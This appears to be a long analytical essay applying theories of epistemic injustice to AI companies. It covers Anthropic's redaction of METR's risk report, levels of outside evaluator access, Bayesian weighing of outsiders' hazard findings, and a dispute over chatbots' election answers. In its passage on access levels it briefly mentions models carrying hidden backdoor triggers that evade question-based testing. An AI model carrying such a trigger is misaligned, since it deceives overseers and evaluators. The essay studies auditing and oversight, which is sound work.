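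Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could accelerate other AI developers, has some merit. If very fast progress is dangerous, the public may be safer without facts that would help rivals go faster, somewhat as it is safer without facts about how to make a pathogen. Competitors could learn which investments pay off even from routine figures on headcount or computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also publicly called for the industry to slow down, so the company's stated reason is consistent with his public position.

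However, the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. When withholding a document serves both a company's commercial interest and the public interest, outsiders cannot tell which one motivated the decision, or whether the company would have withheld the document for the public's sake alone.

The argument about rivals also does not cover everything that Anthropic left out of its public documents. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version of the August risk report to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two. It is hard to see how that wording could have helped a competitor build a better model.

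### Who decides what stays secret

Critics object that the party with an interest in secrecy also judges when secrecy is warranted. Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, tested Anthropic's judgement. On 27 November 2026 he asked the company for METR's full report or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

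Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, justifies all the redactions on the same grounds, that the information is commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

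Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He grants that there is a case against publishing commercial secrets but asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. He adds that White's explanation reinforces the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz similarly wants Congress to subpoena the full version. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

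Anthropic's argument does not fully answer Byrne's request, because rivals learn nothing from a document that a committee keeps confidential. Anthropic could correctly reply that each new reader makes a leak more likely, but White did not make that point in the letter, and METR's staff had already read the material. Hurel and colleagues are little help here because they considered access for private evaluators and researchers but not for government regulators.

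Anthropic's more general answer to its critics is to give up some of the power to judge. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the new terms for METR that the company announced in October. Six METR researchers work in Anthropic's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station inside the largest banks.

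This is a serious answer, because someone who has read the missing passages can contradict the company about them. The terms for the November assessment were apparently looser, since they let Anthropic redact any non-public information. This may be because METR had started work two months before the announcement. The comparison with banks is also generous to Anthropic, because a bank does not choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. And although METR can now tell readers that a redaction is unjustified, it cannot reveal what was redacted.

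## Whether a company can commit this injustice and the public can suffer it

Tom Robinson faced an all-white jury, and Carmita Wood was a Black single mother facing a benefits official. In accusations against AI companies, by contrast, the supposed wrongdoer is an organisation, and the supposed victims may include members of parliament who want to read METR's full report on Anthropic, or professors with secure jobs. Even if a company's secrecy is unjustified, it is epistemic injustice in Fricker's original sense only if an organisation can commit such a wrong and people like these can suffer it.

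### Can anyone commit a hermeneutical injustice?

Fricker holds that a company cannot commit this injustice, because it is structural. The official who failed to understand Wood, for example, did not create the gap in the language. Fricker compared such gaps to holes in the ozone layer, where the people who live under them get burned.

Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, replies that human behaviour causes gaps in shared concepts, just as it causes ozone holes. Listeners help keep a gap open when they ignore someone struggling to express something, or when they interpret a complaint of harassment as an overreaction to harmless flirting. Medina calls these listeners co-perpetrators, even if they mean well, and thinks institutions and people with power have a special duty to do better.

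Fricker accepts that individuals can collude in a hermeneutical injustice and that a bad listener may wrong the speaker. But on her view, someone who is culpable for their part in a broader injustice is a perpetrator only of that part. Medina also denies that one person or a small group can produce a hermeneutical gap, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

Both philosophers mainly had ordinary listeners in mind, who each play a tiny part. An AI company can play a much larger one by choosing a word, using it in its product, reports and evidence to governments, and continuing to use it after people object. Fricker's limit still applies, but a company that plays a large part can bear a lot of blame. A manufacturer that knowingly made most of the chemicals behind an ozone hole could not excuse itself by pointing to everyone who had used a spray can. Still, no company can establish a word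 unless other people adopt it.

Fricker also leaves room for deliberate wrongdoing. A small group might manipulate what everyone knows so skilfully that no individual could reasonably be expected to notice. Ordinary people would then be blameless for their ignorance, and the manipulators would be at fault. Fricker agrees that gaps in shared concepts are typically "made rather than found". A company that deliberately suppressed a concept would therefore be to blame for doing so, even if Fricker would still call the resulting injustice structural. To accuse a company of this, critics would need evidence of its intent, and the histories of "safety" and "hallucination" provide little.

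Companies have the most control over their own complaint forms. If a form has no category for a particular harm, the company has created that gap and is also the listener that fails to understand the complaint.

### What a company knows and why it acts

People often talk about companies as if they had beliefs and aims, though a sceptic might say that only people have motives, so a company cannot suppress anything deliberately. Someone might blame an oil company for a spill, for example, because it knew the risks of putting profits first. Brown (2020) uses this example in *Group Motivation* to raise a problem. Whether an individual deserves blame depends partly on their reason for acting, so anyone who blames a company in the same way has to explain how it can act for one reason rather than another.

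On a summative account of group belief, what a group believes depends on what its members believe. In a simple version, a group believes something if most of its members do, or most of the key ones. On a non-summative account, a group can believe something that none of its members believe. When OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach, most of the company's staff had probably not heard of it. If a company believes only what most of its staff believe, OpenAI did not yet believe that the breach had happened. It is more natural to say that the company knew once the responsible team had recorded it.

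A company's reasons are harder to identify than its beliefs. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, discusses a museum with 100 guards, 60 of whom believe that one of the guards is planning a theft. Of these 60, twenty suspect Albert, twenty suspect Bernard and twenty suspect Cecil. Picking one suspicion as the group's reason would be arbitrary, and combining all three would include suspicions that most of the guards do not share. The group's reason matters because learning that Albert is planning a surprise party would weaken the group's belief only if it rested on suspicion of Albert. Brown argues that a group can believe something for a reason that is not any member's reason for believing it.

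Suppose an AI company stops calling false answers "defects". Its lawyers fear lawsuits, its engineers think the word is inaccurate, and its marketing staff dislike how it sounds. Did the company drop the word to avoid responsibility? Brown suggests that we can get some evidence, though not proof, of whether someone believes something for a particular reason by considering what they would have believed without it. Critics could similarly ask whether the company would have kept "defect" if it had faced no risk of lawsuits, but they would probably need its internal documents to find out.

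Ignorance can excuse a company as well as a person. In *Groups as epistemic and moral agents*, Brown (2024) considers when a group's ignorance is blameless and therefore excuses it. Fricker's rule for individuals is that people who could have known better should have. By that rule, OpenAI is excused for not reporting the Medicare breach before it noticed only if it could not reasonably have checked its records sooner.

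### Bad habits in organisations

A company can also handle knowledge badly without any particular plan to do so. Philosophers call lasting flaws of this kind epistemic vices. Meyer (2023), in *The epistemic vices of corporations*, describes four that Baird and Calvard attribute to organisations:

- *Malevolence* is deliberate opposition to other people's knowledge, for example by deceiving them or hiding things from them.
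- *Insouciance* is indifference to the truth, such as keeping a belief despite contrary evidence.
- *Hubris* is an inflated sense of one's own superiority as a knower.
- *Epistemic injustice* includes, for instance, taking women's contributions less seriously than men's.

Purdue's failure to publish its study of OxyContin could be an example of malevolence, while a company that collected complaints and never read them would show insouciance. Baird and Calvard's list presupposes that organisations can commit epistemic injustice, but showing how they can takes more argument.

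Meyer sets out three ways an organisation can have a vice. Most of its members may have it, its structure or culture may make them behave badly together, or the vice may be one that only groups can have. To find out which vices companies have, Meyer analysed employees' reviews on Glassdoor. He selected 71 adjectives related to knowledge, and a statistical analysis grouped them into six vices: incompetence, dishonesty, unreliability, fragmentation, ambiguity and complexity. Only groups can have the last two. The reviews record employees' impressions rather than how companies treat outsiders, so they cannot show that any company commits epistemic injustice. But they make it easier to see how a harm report could get lost between departments without anyone disbelieving it.

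Philosophers disagree about whether such a company must have bad intentions. As Meyer reports, Fricker thinks a group has a vice of character only if its members jointly commit to a bad motive. Others think it is enough that the group lacks a commitment to good motives, since otherwise an organisation could never be intellectually lazy or cowardly. This second view is persuasive for complaints, because a company can neglect them for years without anyone deciding to.

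Neglect alone is not testimonial injustice, however, because testimonial injustice requires prejudice. A company might be prejudiced through its procedures. Suppose its rule is to read reports from people without technical qualifications last. The rule is sensible if the company has checked and found those reports less reliable. But if it keeps the rule after learning that they are just as reliable, the rule functions as a prejudice, even if no employee is prejudiced.

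Outsiders can respond to such conduct without waiting for a court. The philosopher Cameron Boult holds that blaming someone epistemically means changing one's relationship with them as a knower. *Hermeneutical relationships* (Mitova 2025) extends this idea to contributory injustice. If a company refused to learn its critics' concepts and a journalist stopped taking its summaries on trust for that reason, the journalist would be blaming the company in roughly this sense.

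### What kind of prejudice?

Fricker's main examples involve identity prejudice, which is prejudice based on a social identity such as race or gender. Someone who faces it in court is likely to face it at work and in shops too, and Fricker calls the resulting testimonial injustices systematic. In 2007 Fricker defined hermeneutical injustice as the result of "a structural identity prejudice" in the concepts that a society shares. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy, 2023) quotes a later definition that does not mention identity prejudice and requires only that hermeneutical marginalisation be a significant cause.

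Testimonial injustice can also be incidental, meaning not part of a wider pattern. In her 2007 book, Fricker imagines the referees of a science journal who are dogmatically prejudiced against a certain research method. A scientist who uses the method gets less credibility than they deserve, which is a testimonial injustice even though scientists are not an oppressed group. Experts can therefore be victims if their hearers are prejudiced and not just mistaken. An AI company's staff would resemble these referees if they dismissed all outside research on principle.

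### Joe's call to the police

Joe, who is stalked in *Enduring Love*, is the best-known privileged victim of hermeneutical injustice. He is a white, educated, straight man and a journalist. When he phones the police to say that a man is harassing him, the officer asks whether the man has hurt or threatened him, threatened his property or tried to blackmail him. Joe says no each time and explains that the man wants to convert him. The officer replies that this is not a police matter because the country has religious freedom. The stalker later tries to murder Joe.

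Clanchy sets out four conditions that Fricker's account requires for a hermeneutical injustice:

1. The victim has an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone, who may be themselves.
2. A gap in the concepts that society shares frustrates their attempt to do so.
3. The gap results from the hermeneutical marginalisation of some group.
4. The victim belongs to that group.

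The gap in Joe's case was in the officer's understanding of "harassment". The officer knew the word but assumed that it involved physical harm, damage to property or threats.

Joe's case does not easily meet the fourth condition. Fricker answers that the officer marginalised Joe on this one subject by trivialising the stalker's behaviour, which in effect makes Joe a group of one. Clanchy objects that the officer did this only at the end of the call, after he had misunderstood Joe, so it cannot explain the misunderstanding. Joe is also a journalist, and journalists help make the concepts everyone else uses.

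Clanchy would drop the fourth condition. Most stalking victims are women, but mainly men shaped what people understood by "stalking". Newspapers applied the word to a serial killer in 1976, and film reviewers then used it for the villains of horror films. In 1990 California passed the first American law against stalking after a fan murdered an actress. Someone who learned the word this way might well think that stalkers pursue only women or celebrities. On this account, Joe is harmed as a side effect of women's exclusion. Medina suggests instead that the subordination of non-heterosexual people left people poorly prepared to understand a man stalking another man, though Joe would not belong to that group either.

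Clanchy also imagines Smith, a man whose boss sexually harasses him at a university in the early 1970s. Like Wood, he resigns and cannot explain why to a benefits official. Even if the gap in the language came entirely from the exclusion of groups he does not belong to, it is hard to deny that he suffers the same kind of wrong as Wood. Smith's case is a better argument for dropping the condition than Joe's, because it does not depend on the history of a word.

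In *Speak No Evil*, Beverley doubts that Joe is marginalised, and points out that on Fricker's account a hermeneutical injustice happens only when someone tries to make an experience intelligible. Someone who is asleep can be marginalised without suffering a hermeneutical injustice at that moment. Beverley compares people to salt, marginalisation to water and the injustice to dissolving.

This makes it hard to say that AI companies commit hermeneutical injustice against the public as a whole. Most people have never tried to explain a harm that AI did to them. At most, companies help keep the public in a position where some people will suffer an injustice when they try to explain such a harm.

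### Does the idea lose its force?

Philosophers have applied the concept of hermeneutical injustice to many groups. In a thesis on the subject, Clanchy lists survivors of rape and genocide, disabled people, asexual people, stand-up comedians from minority groups and non-human animals, though Clanchy is sceptical about the last. If the list grows to include professors and ordinary chatbot users, comfortable people could end up using a concept developed for racism and sexism to describe everyday frustrations. Companies might then find it easier to dismiss more serious complaints too.

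An anonymous reviewer of Clanchy's paper raised a more practical worry. If Joe came to you after his phone call, it is unclear how telling him he had suffered a hermeneutical injustice would help you help him.

Fricker deliberately keeps the category wide. Teenagers in the early 1960s, for instance, may have suffered hermeneutical injustice when they failed to explain to their parents what was so great about rock'n'roll. Fricker does not call this oppression, because being a teenager is temporary, and still treats systematic cases as central.

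Clanchy answers the reviewer by emphasising prevention. Giving women a fair part in making concepts would protect both them and Joe, so recognising Joe as a victim does not divert effort from women. Medina says listeners should make more effort to understand more marginalised people. A company that followed this advice would not treat a professor's complaint and a poor worker's as equally urgent just because the same term applied to both.

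These replies work well when a privileged person's difficulty results from someone else's exclusion, but not when a professor cannot name any excluded group. According to Beverley, the philosopher Mona Simion offers a broader account, in which anyone whose difficulty came about unjustly can be a victim, including advantaged groups. Beverley thinks that Fricker's account can handle Simion's example if it weighs people's advantages in making and using concepts against their disadvantages. Simion's account would suit critics of AI companies best, because a company that dishonestly created a gap could wrong everyone who ran into it, though the critics would have to prove the dishonesty.

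### A professor, a data worker and a user

In a hypothetical case, three people have complaints against the same AI company. A professor asks to examine a model's internals to find out whether it deceives people, and the company refuses. A low-paid data worker labels violent material for a contractor and tells a supervisor that the work causes nightmares. An ordinary user follows a chatbot's bad advice, loses money and complains.

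| Condition | Professor | Data worker | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs to make something about themselves understood | Not met: wants to understand the model | Met | Met |
| Fails because shared concepts are missing or unsuitable | Not met | Possibly met | Usually not met |
| The gap results from a group's marginalisation | Not met | Plausible, if there is a gap | Disputed |
| Belongs to that group | Not met | Plausible | Disputed |
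| Hearer gives them too little credibility out of prejudice | Only if the company dismisses outsiders on principle | Possible, and needs evidence | Unlikely for users in general |

The professor has the weakest case for epistemic injustice. The company has not misunderstood the request, and it may even have refused because it expects the professor to find something. Medina offers some support, arguing that people can be wronged as inquirers as well as when they pass on what they know. The company's researchers can read everything the professor publishes, but the professor cannot examine the model's internals. However, universities are among the places where societies form their concepts, so professors are hardly marginalised. The better complaint is that the company is distributing knowledge unfairly. If the company disbelieved a professor because of her race, she would have a complaint much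 like Robinson's, but her lack of access would not be the reason for it.

The data worker's case is stronger. A poorly paid worker for a contractor probably has little say in the concepts that companies, courts and journalists use. There may be a gap even though "trauma" is a familiar word, because a supervisor might associate it with soldiers and police officers and conclude that someone who sits at a desk cannot have it. The worker would then be in a similar position to Joe, except that the worker may belong to the group whose exclusion explains the misunderstanding. If the supervisor instead thinks that poor people invent illnesses to avoid work, the worker suffers testimonial injustice.

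Medina's point about inquirers also applies more clearly to the worker than to the professor. Medina sees nothing wrong with treating someone as an informant, but thinks it can be unjust to treat them *only* as one. A worker may judge thousands of examples, and the company may use every judgement, while neither the company nor the contractor lets the worker question the instructions. Fricker also describes a pre-emptive kind of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps others from asking certain people for information at all. The company could commit this injustice if it never asked data workers about hazards because it assumed they had nothing useful to say.

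It is less clear who wrongs the worker, because the complaint may never get past the contractor. On Fricker's view, the AI company would be culpable only for its own part, such as setting targets that leave no time for breaks or signing a contract with no complaints procedure. Medina would expect more, because he thinks powerful institutions have a special duty to find out what they are failing to hear.

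The average user can normally explain what happened, and nobody is prejudiced against chatbot users as such. Fricker's example of teenagers shows that a group can be marginalised without being oppressed, so users could in principle be marginalised on the subject of AI alone. But users include judges, senators and newspaper editors, who have many opportunities to introduce new concepts. If Beverley is right that people's advantages count as well as their disadvantages, these users are not marginalised.

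Some users have a better claim to have suffered this injustice. Suppose people with a mental illness are the first to become dependent on chatbots in a particular way, and the company ignores their reports, so its support staff never learn to recognise the problem. A healthy, well-paid lawyer who later has the same problem may not be able to make the staff understand it. On Clanchy's account the lawyer is a victim too, and the company could have prevented this by listening to the people who complained first.

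## Whether outside researchers are believed less than they should be

A professor who cannot examine a model's internals can still test it from outside and publish the results. Company staff, officials and journalists then decide how much to believe them. They may fairly discount the results because a test from outside is weaker evidence, or they may do so because they think little of researchers who don't work for AI companies, which would be testimonial injustice. The researcher may not be able to tell which reason applies.

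### What researchers can see of a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that a company could give outside evaluators before releasing a model. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
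|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, read its written reasoning, try versions without safety training, switch filters off | Topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train it further on their own data, see how probable it found each word | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal activity | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

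Most outside researchers have less than AL1, because they can only test the product after its release. If a released chatbot won't explain how to make a toxin, they cannot easily tell whether it is unable to or has been trained to refuse. An evaluator with AL1 can check by putting the same question to a version without safety training. Usage limits may also stop outside researchers from asking enough questions to get a statistically reliable answer. With AL2, an evaluator can see how likely the model was to give a dangerous answer instead of asking hundreds of times and counting. AL3 could reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour and that an evaluator would be unlikely to find by asking questions. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried this deepest kind of access on a closed model.

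Outside evaluators' results also depend on how much time they get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A few organisations get much more. OpenAI and Anthropic have let British and American government institutes examine several versions of their safety filters, along with lists of known weaknesses, and METR's staff now work inside Anthropic's offices.

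Such arrangements depend on contracts that each company negotiates case by case, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders rarely see the terms. A researcher without a contract has to rely on what the company publishes, which seldom includes the exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or left out bad results. The paper rates the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible. Some of its authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and would benefit from wider access, but they accept that many details should stay confidential.

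Researchers without a contract are also bound by the terms of service. Testing a safeguard often means asking for something that the terms forbid, so a researcher may lose their account or face legal action. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour, a promise by AI companies not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. Almost two years later *Frontier AI Auditing* still said that policymakers and developers should introduce safe harbours, which suggests that they were far from standard. It recommends protecting only researchers who follow established good practice, so that careless or malicious users could not claim protection. Without such a promise, a cautious researcher may leave out the most revealing tests and so publish weaker evidence.

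### How much to believe weaker evidence

An example with invented numbers helps to separate a fair discount from an unfair one. Suppose that before any testing, there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain hazard. An outside researcher's test raises an alarm for 60 per cent of models with the hazard and 20 per cent of models without it. An alarm is therefore three times as likely if the model has the hazard. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly an alarm supports the claim that the model has the hazard.

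A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. To account for the alarm, a hearer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 3, which gives 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance.

Suppose a researcher with access has a better test, which raises an alarm for 84 per cent of models with the hazard and only 7 per cent of those without. The likelihood ratio is 12, so an alarm raises the odds that a model has the hazard to 12 to 9, a probability of 57 per cent. Charnock and colleagues expect access to help researchers catch more real dangers and raise fewer false alarms.

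A third hearer is prejudiced against outsiders and treats the likelihood ratio of the first researcher's test as 1.5 instead of its actual value of 3. This hearer ends up with a probability of 14 per cent.

The difference between 57 and 25 per cent comes from access. A hearer who stops at 25 per cent has done nothing wrong, and any complaint the researcher has is against whoever unfairly withheld access. The difference between 25 and 14 per cent is the hearer's error. It is testimonial injustice if prejudice caused it, but an innocent mistake about the researcher's qualifications could produce the same figure, so the arithmetic alone cannot establish the cause.

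The gap of eleven percentage points widens as evidence accumulates. If three outside researchers independently raise the same alarm, a fair hearer multiplies the odds by 3 three times and reaches 75 per cent, while the prejudiced hearer multiplies by 1.5 three times and reaches only 27 per cent. However, real tests are seldom fully independent. Three researchers who use the same public chatbot may make the same mistake for the same reason, and a hearer who suspects this can reasonably stop well short of 75 per cent.

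A hearer who gives an outsider's alarm less weight for lack of access should also be less reassured by an outsider's all-clear. If the outsider's test raises no alarm, the chance of the hazard falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the better test. Companies increasingly cite external evaluations as evidence that their models are safe enough to release. A company that cited a favourable one-week evaluation but dismissed a critical one because a week was too short would be applying a double standard.

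Such a double standard would be better evidence of unfairness than a low estimate of the researchers' credibility alone, because that estimate might be correct. It still wouldn't prove prejudice, since a company might favour good news out of self-interest while privately taking the critical evaluation seriously.

### Refusing access and then pointing to its absence

Critics go further and say that a company can create a credibility deficit for outside researchers by refusing to let them examine a model and then, when they publish a worrying result, objecting that they have not examined it.

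The company may well be responsible for outsiders' weaker evidence, but having weaker evidence isn't a credibility deficit in Fricker's sense. An outsider whose evidence warrants 25 per cent confidence in a claim suffers no deficit if hearers settle on 25 per cent. If a landlord refuses to let a surveyor into the cellar and then truthfully tells buyers that the surveyor never saw it, buyers should take that into account, but they should also ask why the landlord refused.

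If the company's own tests found the same hazard, but it tells the public only that the outsider lacked access, it believes the researcher and is misleading everyone else. That is closer to what Purdue did with its unpublished study than to what the jury did to Tom Robinson. If the company never ran such a test, it can fairly say that the outsider's evidence is incomplete, but it has no better evidence itself.

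Whether the refusal was unfair depends on the reasons for it, and companies have real security reasons for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies. Evaluators can work through the company's own servers, so the model never leaves them, and temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements can limit leaks. If this is right, companies could close some of the gap between 25 and 57 per cent at modest risk. But Charnock and colleagues base this judgement on published research and discussions with experts, and only companies that try AL2 can find out how much staff time it takes.

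### Not being asked

Critics could also appeal to pre-emptive testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice about someone's credibility keeps others from asking for what that person could contribute. It is easy to overlook because no one has to say anything dismissive.

A researcher whom a company refuses access often doesn't fit Fricker's original account of testimonial injustice, because the researcher wants to find something out and may not yet have anything to tell. An outsider with a good idea for a test fits better with Fricker's later work, which includes people who contribute doubts and questions to a shared inquiry. But the company may be refusing because it fears leaks or has no staff to spare, and neither is a prejudice. It may even refuse because it thinks highly of the researcher's abilities and expects them to find a real problem.

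The concept fits better when people already know something relevant. A company that plans its safety tests without consulting anyone who has published on its earlier models may be ignoring available knowledge. If it does so because it assumes outsiders are amateurs, it commits this injustice. Governments can commit it too when they decide whom to consult.

Companies' choice of evaluators is another possible case. The same few names recur in reports of pre-release testing, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. A company has reason to prefer organisations that it knows can keep secrets, so a short list alone is not evidence of prejudice. Stronger evidence would be a company turning down an unfamiliar group whose skills and security were just as good. Outsiders would struggle to show this at present, because there is no agreed standard for comparing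 the groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scheme for accrediting auditors, which would also make this comparison possible.

### When a company could answer and doesn't

Even without access, hearers can sometimes learn from how a company responds. Suppose the outside researcher's alarm has put the chance of a hazard at 25 per cent, and the company could settle the matter with a quick internal check. Suppose also that the company would publish a refutation 80 per cent of the time if the claim were false, and would have none to publish if it were true. Silence is then five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so if the company says nothing, a hearer should raise the chance to about 63 per cent. That is higher than the researcher with access could justify with a single alarm.

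This result depends heavily on how often the company refutes false criticisms. If it refuted only one in ten, its silence would raise the chance that a criticism is true only from 25 to 27 per cent. People therefore have more reason to worry about an unanswered criticism when the company promptly answers the ones it can rebut.

A company can answer outside researchers with little effort and without giving away secrets. When METR evaluated a model for OpenAI, the company confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Charnock and colleagues include yes-or-no statements of this kind in the most basic level of information that a company can give evaluators. The reliability of such a statement depends on the company's honesty, but a false one is risky for the company because a leak or a lawsuit could expose it.

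Companies may have other reasons for staying silent. They may receive more claims than they can check, or their lawyers may advise against commenting on any. A detailed refutation of a claim about a safeguard could help people bypass it. And sometimes the company doesn't know the answer, as was the case for OpenAI in the weeks before it noticed the Medicare breach. Hearers should draw a strong conclusion from silence only when the company could check the claim easily, could publish the answer safely, and normally does so.

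### Chatbots and the 2026 midterm elections

A dispute over chatbots' answers to American voters shows how hard it can be to tell whether outside researchers are believed less than they should be. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI products commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The firm Dewey Digital took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked each product those questions word for word. By late October it had collected about 152,000 answers on 63 close races.

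In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong. The nonprofit judged that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Answers from Anthropic's Claude were outdated or wrong one time in three, those from Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and those from ChatGPT one time in ten.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. An API lets programmers send questions directly to a model, without the public website or app. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

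Independent researchers have made the same point as Anthropic. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health advice, explains that a model may answer the same question differently through the developer interface and the chatbot, because the chatbot has standing instructions and may remember earlier conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also warns that chatbot users don't encounter the developer interface. The problem was already known in early 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half the answers inaccurate. They disclosed in the Las Vegas Sun that the chatbots' websites don't always give the same answers.

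Anthropic was therefore using a standard argument about evidence, which doesn't suggest contempt for outsiders and was specific enough for the nonprofit to answer. The strength of the nonprofit's reply depends on how many questions it repeated on the website and how similar the "comparable" results were. But a website test directly addresses the objection, so anyone who accepted the objection should also give the reply some weight. Even if the developer interface had caused half of Claude's errors, one answer in six would still have been wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT, if that figure was sound.

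Anthropic hedged its objection with the word "may." The company knows which safeguards work through its developer interface, although it may not have known which settings the nonprofit chose. It could put the nonprofit's questions to the Claude website and publish the error rate, which would take little time or money and reveal no secrets. Until it does, hearers can draw a conclusion from the fact that it hasn't settled the matter, but only a modest one, because the nonprofit published its figures just eight days before the election, when Anthropic had other work to do.

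The objection also partly resembles the landlord's remark about the cellar. Researchers use developer interfaces partly because collecting thousands of answers from a website is slow and expensive. They can try to copy the chatbot's settings, but according to *Challenges of Auditing* they cannot do so fully, and not all the settings are public. An AI company could remove much of the difficulty by giving researchers an interface that behaves like its website.

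Another test is whether a company applies the same standard to favorable results. Benchmark scores also usually come from developer interfaces, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026) states the problem in its title. A company that thinks the developer interface is a poor guide to its chatbot's mistakes should be equally careful about using high scores from that interface to describe the chatbot's abilities.

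Access would also have improved the study by showing what voters ask chatbots. The nonprofit had to guess this from Google searches, whereas Anthropic can look at the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were specifically about elections or voting. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share above 5 per cent by election day. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as elections for judges. The nonprofit had studied close races for Congress and governor, where voters have plenty of other information. With Anthropic's figures in advance, it might have tested the contests in which people rely on chatbots most.

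### Looking for prejudice

There is little direct evidence that people disbelieve outside researchers out of prejudice. The young researchers at Stanford and Cornell were describing universities, and Timnit Gebru was a Google employee, not an outsider. Neither case shows whether people believed someone less than the evidence justified.

Some evidence suggests that outside researchers are believed. Journalists reported the nonprofit's election figures despite Anthropic's objection, and noyb's complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen made news around the world. When Liam Byrne wanted to know how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, he asked for METR's full report rather than more assurances from the company. But these are public successes, and a researcher whom nobody believed would be much less likely to appear in the news.

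An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would write a short report of a hazard in a fictional AI model and show it to company staff, officials and journalists. They would tell some readers that the author works for a leading AI company and others that the author works for a small nonprofit. They would separately vary whether the report says the author had full access to the model or only public access. Each reader would estimate how likely the hazard is before and after reading. The model has to be fictional because company staff may have good private reasons to doubt a report about a real one.

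Readers ought to believe the report more when its author had access, so that difference would not count as prejudice. A difference between employers, with access held constant, would be more suspicious. But readers might reasonably treat an employer as a clue to an author's skill, so every version should give the author the same qualifications and record of past findings. If employers still made a difference, readers would be responding to something other than the evidence they were given. Half the reports could conclude that the model is safe, to test whether readers discount outsiders only when they report problems. The names could also vary, to test for prejudice about race or sex.

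The experiment need not be very large. If readers' estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 80 readers in each of two groups would usually be enough to detect an 11-point difference, the size of the hearer's error in the example above. Journalists would be easier to recruit than employees of frontier AI companies, who would need permission to take part.

People who know they are being studied may also try harder to be fair, so a second study should look at real decisions. Researchers could collect old claims about AI hazards, find out how credible they seemed to companies and officials at the time, and check which turned out to be true. Suppose officials had given a set of outsiders' claims a 30 per cent chance of being true, on average, and half proved correct. If the same officials had judged insiders' claims accurately, this would suggest that they had underrated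 outsiders in particular. Finding out which claims were true would be hard, because only the company has the records for many of them.

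## Whether industry insiders are believed more than they should be

An official can judge outside researchers fairly and still ignore them because the official trusts company staff even more. The insiders may then have a credibility excess even though the outsiders have no credibility deficit. Staff who have seen a model's test results deserve to be believed more than outsiders about those results. It is harder to tell whether they are believed more than they deserve, and philosophers disagree about whether such an excess would wrong anyone.

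### Can too much credibility be an injustice?

Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, notes that in 1998 Miranda Fricker counted any mismatch between the credibility people get and the credibility they deserve as an injustice, if prejudice about social identity caused it. By 2007 she no longer thought that excess credibility was normally an injustice, because it doesn't usually insult the speaker, and because credibility isn't generally scarce, so a hearer who believes one speaker too much need not believe anyone else less. She made an exception for someone who gets too much credibility for years, who may become dogmatic and unresponsive to criticism and so be harmed as a knower. In AI, this exception would make over-praised executives the victims, which is not the harm that critics of the companies are complaining about.

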